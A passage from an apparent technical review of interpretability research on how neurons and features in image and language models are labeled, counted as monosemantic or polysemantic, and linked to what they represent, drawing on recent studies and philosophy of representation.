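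They tried this on tasks involving numbers, verbs, locations and expressions of time. One task, for example, was naming a country's capital. For each task, they chose neurons whose descriptions mentioned the concept, starting with the highest-scoring ones. On most tasks, copying these neurons changed the answer about as often as copying neurons chosen at random. Neurons with number descriptions did better than chance, but much worse than neurons chosen for firing on the relevant tokens and not on others.

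The comparison with neurons chosen by their activations helps show whether the problem is the descriptions or neurons in general. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron reliably changed the answer, so even a perfect description of one neuron might fail this test. But in the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons whose activations best tracked the concept accounted for 80 percent of the effect. Some groups of neurons therefore did carry the concept, but the descriptions were a poor guide to finding them.

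## Deciding whether a unit does one thing or several

A description can predict a unit's activations well and still list several things, such as "Colorado, and occasionally tornadoes". Whether the unit counts as monosemantic or polysemantic then depends on how many meanings the labeler decides that is. There is no standard rule for deciding, and the choice of rule can change the result a great deal. In image networks, the reported share of polysemantic units rose from 31 to about 85 percent, and a stricter rule may explain much of that rise. For language models, published figures have gone from under 2 percent of neurons being interpretable to researchers to about 90 percent having one main function.

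### What goes into a count

Counting a unit's functions requires a standard for when two meanings belong together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who only requires each meaning to resemble the one before it would count one function, while a researcher who requires every pair to be related might count two, because a pair of letters and a phrase about home improvement have little in common. Cammarata calls this kind of growth recursive generalization and treats the later meanings as part of one function. His standard is lenient, since a long enough chain can connect almost any two meanings.

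The count also depends on how weak an activation can be and still matter. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations bring in other voyages and steam engines. To put invented numbers on this, suppose such a neuron has activations of 8 to 10 on 20 tokens about the *Titanic*, 3 to 5 on 80 tokens about other voyages and 1 to 2 on 400 tokens about steam engines, out of 10,000 tokens in all:

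| Activations that count | Tokens | What they are about |
|---|---|---|
| at least half the maximum | 20 | the *Titanic* |
| at least a quarter of the maximum | 100 | the *Titanic*, other voyages |
| top 1 percent of tokens | 100 | the *Titanic*, other voyages |
| top 5 percent of tokens | 500 | the *Titanic*, other voyages, steam engines |

Percentiles are the more common choice, but they select the same share of tokens however often a neuron fires. If a neuron fires on only 20 of 10,000 tokens, its top 1 percent includes 80 tokens on which it doesn't fire. Cammarata prefers to use each neuron's own range of activations.

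Many recent language models raise a further question, because their neurons can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones. Such a neuron computes

$$a(x) = \sigma(g \cdot x)\,(r \cdot x)$$

where *x* is the list of numbers that reaches it, and *g* and *r* are lists of weights set by training. The factor σ(*g*·*x*) works as a gate, which is close to zero when closed and positive when open. The other factor can have either sign. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector *w* to the model's running total, so it pushes either along *w* or in the opposite direction.

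Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate units, called "poles". A neuron with one job at each pole therefore counts as two units with one job each, although a researcher who counts whole neurons might call it polysemantic. If 90 percent of poles have one job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then 81 percent of neurons have one job at each pole, and even those neurons may have two jobs altogether.

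Researchers will tend to find fewer meanings in a neuron if they describe it by what it adds rather than by what makes it fire. In the formula, many values of *x* can make the neuron fire, but it can only add multiples of *w*. However, *w* may itself mix several concepts.

### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

In 2023, the OpenAI project that described the neurons of GPT-2 XL found about 1.7 percent of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Only 0.3 percent had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. That year, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model out of 14 on a rubric. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project, published a very different estimate for Qwen3-32B in October 2026.

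| | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | about 1.7% interpretable | median of 0 out of 14 | about 90% have one main job |
| Model | GPT-2 XL | a small one-layer model | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | neuron | neuron | pole |
| Method | GPT-4 writes a description and a scorer tests it | a rater fills in a rubric | preliminary audits with newer tools |
| What counts as success | the description predicts the activations | the rater has a hypothesis that fits | the pole has one main job, often with related offshoots |

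These figures measure different things. A neuron that responds only to a spelling pattern does one thing, but it would fail OpenAI's test if GPT-4 described the subject of the texts instead. A neuron that does two things could pass if the description mentioned both. The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent therefore doesn't show how much more common single-purpose units have become, because measuring that would require applying the same rule to both networks.

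Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron, comes closer to such a comparison. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural features, without changing the model's size or training data, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. The original design still produces messy late layers when retrained, so better tools alone can't explain the improvement. This is good evidence that architecture affects how interpretable a neuron looks, at least in image models.

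The retrained versions, which Cammarata trained across a 300-fold range of sizes, also show how granularity affects the count of a neuron's jobs. In a small version, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in larger versions separate neurons respond to specific kinds. Each of these neurons counts as having one job, but that is easier to accept for the one in the small version because English has the word "car".

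For Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs and 2 to 4 percent are "not yet understood". These groups add up to about 100 percent, which leaves no room for a group of poles with two clear but unrelated jobs. Such poles may be absent or very rare, or they may be among those not yet understood. A summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) describes the last group as looking like "arbitrary mixtures", which is a stronger claim than Cammarata's because a pole that nobody understands could have one job that is hard to put into words.

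Cammarata says the 90 percent figure depends on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count together. In Cammarata's experience, counting more weak activations mostly adds related meanings and does not make neurons unintelligible. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted, but these samples were small.

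The labeler's tools also affect whether a unit seems to do one thing or several. The *Titanic* neuron at first seemed to have several unrelated functions, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the word "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata reports that apparently unrelated functions almost always turn out to have a similar explanation.

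This is a fair reason to doubt that some neurons labeled polysemantic really are. But rechecking only the neurons that seem to have unrelated functions can lower the polysemantic count but not raise it. An unbiased check would examine neurons that seem to have one function just as carefully, in case the tool missed another.

In a reply to the essay, interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim accepts that people have misread some neurons. For example, a neuron that seems to respond to both cars and dogs may really respond to V shapes, much like Mu and Andreas's vertical-rails unit. Heimersheim is less convinced that researchers now understand what the neurons do, because the examples that activate a neuron most may give "a plausible but incomplete story". This objection applies directly to the 90 percent figure, since a count based on strong activations will miss any meaning that appears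 only among weaker ones.

Heimersheim still thinks superposition is more likely than not, because language models seem to carry out more independent computations than they have neurons. In some experiments, Cammarata reduced a layer to ten neurons and found no superposition, but Heimersheim would not have expected any there, since superposition works well only with many neurons.

The dispute over superposition is separate from the question of how many meanings a neuron has. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, for instance when features are at right angles but don't line up with the neurons. The rotated lamp and grass units each respond to both things, yet the layer has as many units as features. Evidence against superposition therefore doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning.

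### Counting circuits instead of texts

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a more technical study that Goodfire published in November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron does one thing or several can depend on what one treats as a single concept. They therefore count the neuron's computational functions and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as a secondary question.

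For each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive its activation and how later neurons use its output. They group these small circuits into "modes", so that two firings belong to the same mode if the network produces and uses them in a similar way. Most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for the vast majority of their causal effect. The rest have a few modes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

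Counting modes depends less on whether English has a word for a group of texts. If the network handles knives, forks and spoons through the same circuit, they form one mode even if no one thinks of the word "cutlery". But the procedure still needs a standard for how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode, and a stricter standard would produce more modes. Researchers must also choose whether to weight modes by their effect. The Colorado neuron has two modes, but a researcher who ignores rare ones would count one.

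*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method for image networks, identifies a separate circuit for each meaning of a polysemantic neuron and then treats the neuron as several "virtual" neurons with one meaning each. Dreyer and colleagues would report three monosemantic units where Tigges and colleagues would report one neuron with three modes.

Grouping procedures can also find tidy groups where the network has none. One control is to repeat the analysis on random directions, and Tigges and colleagues include such baselines. This control is important because random combinations of neurons in BERT looked as coherent as single neurons when people read only the top sentences. If random directions had as few modes as neurons do, we could learn little about neurons in particular from their small number of modes.

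Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in several ways:

- **Detection.** Using only the description, a judge model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations undid 73 percent of the damage that removing the neuron causes, out of the maximum that could be undone.
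- **Writing new text.** A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most informative, because it measures what the network loses when a description replaces the neuron. If removing a neuron raised the model's error by 0.10, and 0.08 of that increase could be undone, the descriptions would undo about 0.058. The detection result is weaker evidence, because random text rarely mentions any American state, so the description "American states" would do almost as well as "Colorado". Writing text that strongly activates the neuron shows that the description contains at least one real trigger, but a neuron with two meanings could pass this test with text about only one of them.

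A neuron can pass all of these tests and still have more than one meaning. For example, the description "Colorado, and occasionally tornadoes" is short and could predict the neuron's activations very well. The results support the claim that short descriptions cover the strong activations of most neurons, which is useful in itself, but they don't show how many meanings each neuron has.

### Measurements of sparsity

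Part of the Goodfire study, and much of the response to it, concerns sparsity, or how few neurons a model needs at once. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning its layers contain many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent.

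This experiment ranks neurons against one another on a single token, whereas the cut-off for a label depends on how one neuron's activations rank across many tokens. An activation can be strong by one ranking and weak by the other, so the result doesn't by itself justify ignoring weak activations when counting meanings. Tigges and colleagues ranked each neuron's own activations, which is more relevant to labels, and found that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The remaining activations have less effect but make up 94 percent of the total, so a researcher interested in rare behavior might still want to examine them.

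inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9 percent. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the larger model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models, which have no separate experts, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times.

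Goodfire's figure for the share of active neurons kept depends on the method of counting. Tigges and colleagues reported 7.8 percent, leaving one expert untouched because it is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share rose to about 18 percent. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered it to 12 percent.

These numbers affect how hard it would be to trace a whole computation through neurons, but they don't show what any neuron means. A neuron that fires on 100 tokens in a million is very sparse, even if half of those tokens are about dice and half about poetry. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons are as sparse as SAE features, but this doesn't show what any neuron means either.

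Another of inneratom-ai's results bears more directly on meaning. The strongest activations of neurons in experts fall on unusually few distinct tokens, which makes the neurons look selective, but this holds only for the tokens that the router sends them. When inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with an ordinary clustering program in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. For example, if a router sends an expert mostly recipes, a neuron that would also respond to tax law looks like a recipe neuron.

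That may be a fair description of what the neuron does in the working model, since text about tax law rarely reaches it. inneratom-ai has not run the check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. The group plans a labeling study to test the 90 percent figure directly, but has not yet published it.

### One neuron and two Johns

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, count a neuron's meanings by what it adds to the output. They report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

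To find out what a neuron contributes, they read its output vector *w* with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Unlike a direct multiplication of *w* by the output matrix, the J-lens includes an estimate of what the layers in between do. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in a later part of the network changes when a number in an earlier part changes slightly. Averaging Jacobians over many positions in many texts gives one matrix *M* for each layer, and

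$$\text{token scores} \approx M\, w$$

shows which tokens the neuron tends to make more likely. For a negative activation, the scores change sign.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average. Their improved version of the readout mostly discards the groups of activations that give poor results. It also filters out spurious tokens, which in effect edits the vocabulary a neuron's label can come from.

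Methods of this kind usually produce a distribution over tokens, so effects that no single token expresses, such as a more formal tone, are hard to read (mischief, 2026, *the logit lens zoo*). Gurnee and colleagues designed the J-lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, so it may work less well for everything else.

Shone and Dunlap's main example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts. One prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and the other is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's existing description, which Choi and colleagues' method produced from texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. Someone who saw only the two contexts would probably call the neuron polysemantic, while someone who saw only the output would call it a John neuron.

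The shared word "John" is one string of letters but refers to at least two people or things, so whether it makes the neuron monosemantic depends partly on which of these the labeler counts. The model's list of tokens cannot show the difference because both uses have the same spelling. An output vocabulary merges things that share a name, just as the word "mammal" merges cats and dogs.

Other prompts could help decide whether the neuron does one thing or two. If it also adds "John" when the answer is John Lennon or John Locke, then "the next name is John" describes its one job well. If it adds "John" only for the password tool and the Gospel, it handles two particular facts that happen to have the same answer. Finding "Johnny" and "Jonathan" among the other tokens in the readout would also point to the name, while "apostle" would suggest that the vector carries information about one particular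 John.

Whether a neuron counts as having one function also depends on what the label is for. Treating the neuron as having one function works for making the model say "John", but not for detecting discussion of password cracking, because the neuron also fires on the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap test both steering and detection in their companion post, choosing neurons using activating passages, descriptions and J-lens readouts together. They find that the neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

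The difference between input and output may also explain an apparent conflict about Llama. Liu and colleagues found that about five distinct conditions make each neuron fire in Llama-3.1-8B, the base version of the model with the John neuron. A neuron with five such conditions can still add only one vector or its opposite. Shone and Dunlap also ask whether a neuron contributes unrelated concepts at once, so a neuron that adds one concept when positive and another when negative doesn't qualify. Their 1 percent is a share of sampled cases, so it doesn't correspond to the 2 to 4 percent of poles that Cammarata doesn't yet understand.

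### Measures that avoid labels

Some researchers try to measure monosemanticity without describing the unit at all. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use the model's weights alone. They multiply a neuron's output vector by the output matrix, which gives a score *z* for every token, and compute the kurtosis of these scores:

$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{s}\right)^4$$

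Here *N* is the number of tokens, μ the average score and *s* the standard deviation. A bell-shaped distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis is much higher when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close to the average. The researchers take a high value as a sign of a single concept.

Earlier researchers had identified "concept vectors", neurons that promote coherent sets of tokens. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95 percent in OLMo-7B. This supports the measure, although neurons already known to promote coherent sets of tokens could be expected to score high on a measure based on tokens.

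Kurtosis measures how few tokens a neuron affects, regardless of whether those tokens are related. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a neuron that raises the scores of ten words for dogs by the same amount and leaves the other scores unchanged has a kurtosis of about 10,000. A neuron that does the same for five words for dogs and five words about tax has the same kurtosis. One that does it for 20 words for dogs has a kurtosis of only about 5,000, although all its words are related. A person or a language model still has to judge whether the affected tokens share a meaning.

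Avrahamy and colleagues also use kurtosis to split neurons into parts. Their method, ROTATE, searches for a direction *v* that has a high kurtosis but stays close to the neuron's weight vector *w*, by minimizing

$$-\lambda \log\left(1+\text{Kurt}(z_v)\right) + 1 - \cos(w,v)$$

where *z<sub>v</sub>* holds the token scores for *v*, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. It then masks the tokens that contributed most to the kurtosis and searches again. The researchers repeat this 50 times for each weight vector, so the number of directions is a setting and not a count of the neuron's meanings.

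They test the directions by labeling them. A language model describes each direction from its top 50 tokens and the texts that match it best, then writes some examples that fit the description and others that don't. A direction passes if the fitting examples activate the neuron significantly more strongly than the others. Between 46 and 71 percent of the directions passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33 to 49 percent for SAE features and 17 to 25 percent for a random baseline. The directions therefore capture something about what makes the neurons fire, even though the search for them used no texts.

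The token list still affects the results. The researchers had to mask "glitch tokens", which the model saw too rarely in training and whose extreme values would otherwise draw the search toward them. They also chose layers whose activations align well with the vocabulary. In other layers, a low kurtosis could mean that the neuron mixes several concepts or that token scores describe the neuron poorly.

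For image networks, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, replace the token list with an embedding model. Their score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the unit strongly:

$$\text{score}(u) = \frac{\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j \cos(e_i,e_j)}{\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j}$$

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the unit's activation on image *i*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is the image's embedding. A unit scores highly if the images that activate it have similar embeddings.

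The score depends on which images the embedding model treats as alike, even though the formula contains no words. The invented vertical-rails unit fires on 40 cradle patches, 30 bus patches and 30 fire-escape patches. Suppose it fires equally strongly on all of them, and the embedding model gives two patches a similarity of 0.8 if they show the same kind of object and 0.2 if they don't. Of the 4,950 pairs, 1,650 show the same kind of object, so the unit scores 0.4. A unit that fired only on cradles would score 0.8. If the embedding model responded to line patterns instead of objects, and gave every pair of rail patches a similarity of 0.8, the rails unit would score 0.8 too.

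## From a label to what a unit represents

When a labeler returns "basketball" for a unit, the result shows only that this word matches the unit's activations better than the other available words. Researchers often go further and conclude that the unit represents basketballs, which requires three more premises: the vocabulary contains the right concept, no rival concept fits the probe data equally well, and the network uses the unit as a source of information about basketballs. The vertical-rails unit shows how the first premise can fail. The other two can fail even when the vocabulary contains the right word.

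### Labels that fit equally well

Freiesleben describes a collection of images in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A researcher who uses these images to look for a network's representation of basketballs may instead find its representation of the color orange.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 probe images show basketballs, all of them orange, and nothing else in the collection is orange. A unit fires on 45 of the basketball images and 5 of the others. The researcher then adds 50 images of orange cones and pumpkins and 50 images of basketballs in other colors. The unit fires on 40 of the cone and pumpkin images and 5 of the new basketball images.

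| Label | IoU on the original images | IoU after adding 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| orange thing | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| orange basketball | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| orange thing OR basketball | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Among the original images, all four labels apply to the same 50, so no measure of fit could distinguish them. The added images make the labels distinguishable because they show orange things that aren't basketballs and basketballs that aren't orange.

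The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined before that date is therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second implies that emeralds not examined by then are blue.

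For any label, another label fits the probe images equally well. For example, "orange in the probe images and blue everywhere else" gets exactly the same score as "orange". Adding images doesn't help, because they become probe images too. Goodman's answer was to prefer words that people have already used successfully in predictions. An ordinary vocabulary builds that preference into the labeler, because it doesn't include words like "grue".

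Goodman showed that the case for rejecting "grue" because of its longer definition depends on the starting vocabulary. If "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" are the basic words, the definition of "green" needs a date. The length of a compositional explanation depends on the word list in the same way, since "vertical rails" is a single concept only if the list includes it.

Researchers have an advantage over someone studying emeralds because they can run a network on new inputs whenever they like. They also know that a network can't respond to whether an image belongs to the probe data unless something in the image reveals it. But more realistic versions of the problem remain. The Apertus feature whose description was about headings in one corpus and assembly language in another behaves a little like "grue".

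New data can separate two labels only if some input fits one and not the other. Photographs of poodles can separate "dog" from "terrier" because they fit only "dog". Nothing can separate "bus" from "autobus", or "dog" from a complete list of dog breeds, because these differ only in wording. Other labels, such as "triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles", differ in meaning but fit exactly the same inputs. To choose between them, a researcher would have to find out whether the network compares lengths or angles.

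### Mistakes or a second meaning

Suppose a unit fires on basketballs and also on some pumpkins. It might represent basketballs, in which case firing on a pumpkin is a mistake, or it might represent "basketball or pumpkin", in which case it isn't. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies it to machine learning. If a unit represents whatever makes it fire, it can never be wrong, because anything that causes an apparent mistake becomes part of what the unit represents.

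Labeling methods assume an answer to this question without justification. Network Dissection counts the pumpkins as errors, which lower the score for "basketball". A labeler that can use OR adds "pumpkin" to the label whenever that raises the IoU, and so treats the pumpkins as part of what the unit represents.

Many philosophers answer Fodor by tying a state's content to its function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains that, on this approach, content depends partly on what produces the state and partly on what the system is set up to do with it. Firing on a pumpkin is a mistake if later layers use the unit only to recognize basketballs, but not if they use it to recognize round orange things.

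Some theories hold that a unit's function comes from the history of the system it belongs to. Suppose a being called Swampman came into existence by chance with the internal organization of a person. On a strictly historical theory, Swampman's inner states would represent nothing at first. Networks with random weights are roughly similar, since training has given their units no function. SAE features from such networks can still get high-scoring descriptions, so a description can be accurate about a feature that has no content according to these theories.

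### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas like these into tests. The tests apply to the pattern of activations that a component produces across a set of inputs, and a single unit can be such a component. Harding proposes that the pattern represents a property if it meets three criteria:

1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
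2. **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** An activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

To test for information, a researcher trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the activations alone. The information that the activations *h* carry about the property *Z* is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. If half the images show something orange, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new images then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

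This criterion is easy to meet. In its account of this tradition, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer carries information about temperature. In the basketball example, the unit carries as much information about basketballs as about orange things on the original images.

To test for use, the researcher changes an activation so that it carries less information about the property but keeps its information about other properties. If the output gets worse, the system was using the information. Harding illustrates why the other information must be kept with BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children … at us", where "waves" is correct and "wave" is not. If removing information about singular and plural makes BERT choose badly, BERT may have been using that information, or the change may also have scrambled information about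 the structure of the sentence.

To test for misrepresentation, a researcher corrects an activation instead. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can change the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT's classification of the sentence improves, the original activation misrepresented the word.

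Philosophers disagree about this last criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes its own standards for beliefs and finds the criterion redundant for that purpose. It is still useful for unit labels, because without some idea of error a researcher can't say whether the pumpkins are mistakes.

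By these criteria, a high IoU or a good description score is evidence only that a unit carries information about a concept. Copying activations from one input to another, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-2 XL, comes closer to testing whether the model uses that information. Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition, and accepts that representation comes in degrees.

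### Freiesleben's case against single units

For Freiesleben, part of a model represents a concept only if it meets two conditions. It must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it must remove or alter the concept's role in the model's predictions. The first condition is stricter than Harding's information criterion in one respect, because a unit that turns off whenever a dog appears carries information about dogs but fails the condition.

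He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, along with others that people don't use, but he concludes that the evidence doesn't show that single units represent them. A network could instead spread a concept across many units.

For the second condition, Freiesleben relies on a follow-up to Network Dissection that removed units from networks one at a time. Overall performance barely changed, and performance on a class fell by about 8 percent on average, though by 50 percent in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 of ResNet's "airplane" units would probably do little harm to its recognition of airplanes. That doesn't follow, because when only one unit is removed, the other 36 may make up for the loss, so the prediction needs to be tested separately.

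He also cites experiments that discouraged units from responding selectively to particular classes during training. Discouraging selectivity could improve a network's performance, while encouraging it made performance worse. A network can therefore do well without units that match its classes, but the experiments don't show what the selective units in an ordinary network do.

Freiesleben says he would change his mind if he saw a network whose units are active for human concepts, and in which removing those units destroys the concepts' role in its predictions. Few published labels come with such a test.

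### What removing or boosting a unit adds

Removing a unit shows whether the network needs it for some output, and boosting it shows whether extra activation is enough to change the output. Either result can be evidence against a label that fits the unit's activations well. Suppose removing the basketball unit lowers a classifier's accuracy from 90 to 60 percent on basketballs and from 90 to 62 percent on traffic cones, but doesn't affect its accuracy on golf balls. The label "basketball" would then seem too narrow to describe what the unit does.

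These accuracies don't depend on the unit's label. But to say what the network has lost, a researcher must name what basketballs and traffic cones share and golf balls lack. "Orange" fits, and so does "often used outdoors on a hard surface". As before, the researcher may have no word for the shared property, or more than one that fits equally well. The classifier's list of classes also limits the result. If it has no class for pumpkins, its accuracy can't show whether removing the unit affects how the network responds to them.

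Researchers also rely on a vocabulary before the experiment begins. Harding's test for use requires that the intervention leave other properties unchanged, but nobody can train a probe for every property, so researchers have to pick a finite list. Harding suggests the list could come from experts or from the model itself. It can be long, since probes take little compute to train, but it will still omit any property that nobody has thought of, and such a property could be what the intervention actually disturbed.

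Sometimes even a good list isn't enough. If two properties nearly always occur together in the training data, it may be impossible to change the information about one without changing the information about the other. Harding accepts that it can then be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the internal signal, from its content, the thing represented. Removing a unit changes the vehicle, and researchers infer the content by interpreting the effects. They don't even agree on what the vehicle is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use "feature" for neurons, directions in activation space, elements of an SAE's dictionary and parts of circuits.

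Very detailed experiments can also leave room for rival descriptions. Barez and colleagues cite small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained the learned algorithm using representation theory, a branch of mathematics. A second team argued that this was incomplete and proposed an explanation based on cosets, which divide a group into equal parts. A third found both explanations incomplete and offered a framework that covers them. All three teams reverse-engineered the networks carefully, but they described their findings using different mathematical concepts.

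### Concepts for which people have no word

All of this assumes that human language contains the right description. Freiesleben suspects that, for prediction alone, the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do. A network that recognizes sweaters might rely on a fine texture that sweaters typically have but people ignore, because shape is easier to see from a distance.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a possible sign of this in a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy drops to between 50 and 65 percent in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may hold the familiar ones in a form that is harder to read out, so the drop alone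 isn't evidence of a new concept.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should invent words for such concepts. They accept that a longer description in ordinary language may always be possible, but compare relying on one to managing without the word "house", which would be tedious and would rule out compounds like "houseboat". They also think a new word guards against wishful thinking. Someone who calls a unit a "sentiment neuron" will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment, while an unfamiliar name is a reminder that it may not.

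They tried this with Google's language model Gemma. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding. Each training example paired a preferred response with a rejected one, so the word came to stand for the difference between them.

- **Length.** Plain Gemma never met a request for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words on the test instructions. With the new word in the request, it did so much more often.
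- **Diversity.** The task was to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds it within 10 tries 69 percent of the time, but Gemma kept choosing 5 or 7 and would succeed only about 20 percent of the time after 100 tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied.
- **Quality.** The preferred responses were those that Gemma itself had rated highest. When asked for "extremely good" responses, using the new word for "good", Gemma produced text that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. "Extremely not good" responses averaged 3.2 and included refusals.

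None of the three experiments names an existing unit. In the first two, people teach the model concepts they can already name. Only the quality experiment starts from the model, and it captures Gemma's ratings as a whole without showing what they depend on.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, and then asked the model, Gemma, what the words meant. To check an explanation, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured how far the responses moved from Gemma's usual behavior toward the training examples.

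| What the prompt contained | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| the new word | 92% |
| the model's longer explanation of it | 83% |
| the best one-word synonym the model offered | 39% |
| the first synonym it offered | 25% |

The longer explanations did almost as well as the words, which supports the view that ordinary language is often enough. In one exception, a word that made the model say "like" more often, the explanation closed only 32 percent of the gap, while the word itself closed 103 percent. People could already describe all seven concepts, so the experiment doesn't show how well explanations would work for a concept that people lack.

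The model's synonyms were sometimes strange. For a new word that produced single-sentence answers, one was "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4, even though Gemini had not been trained on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

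In automated labeling, if the explainer and the scorer both use "lack" in a sense that people don't, a description containing the word could score well and still mislead human readers. No published work appears to have measured how often this happens with unit descriptions.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can also learn a concept from examples, without a name for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. They treated a concept as a direction *v* in the network's activations. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one that it had considered, and looked for a direction with few nonzero entries that satisfied

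$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

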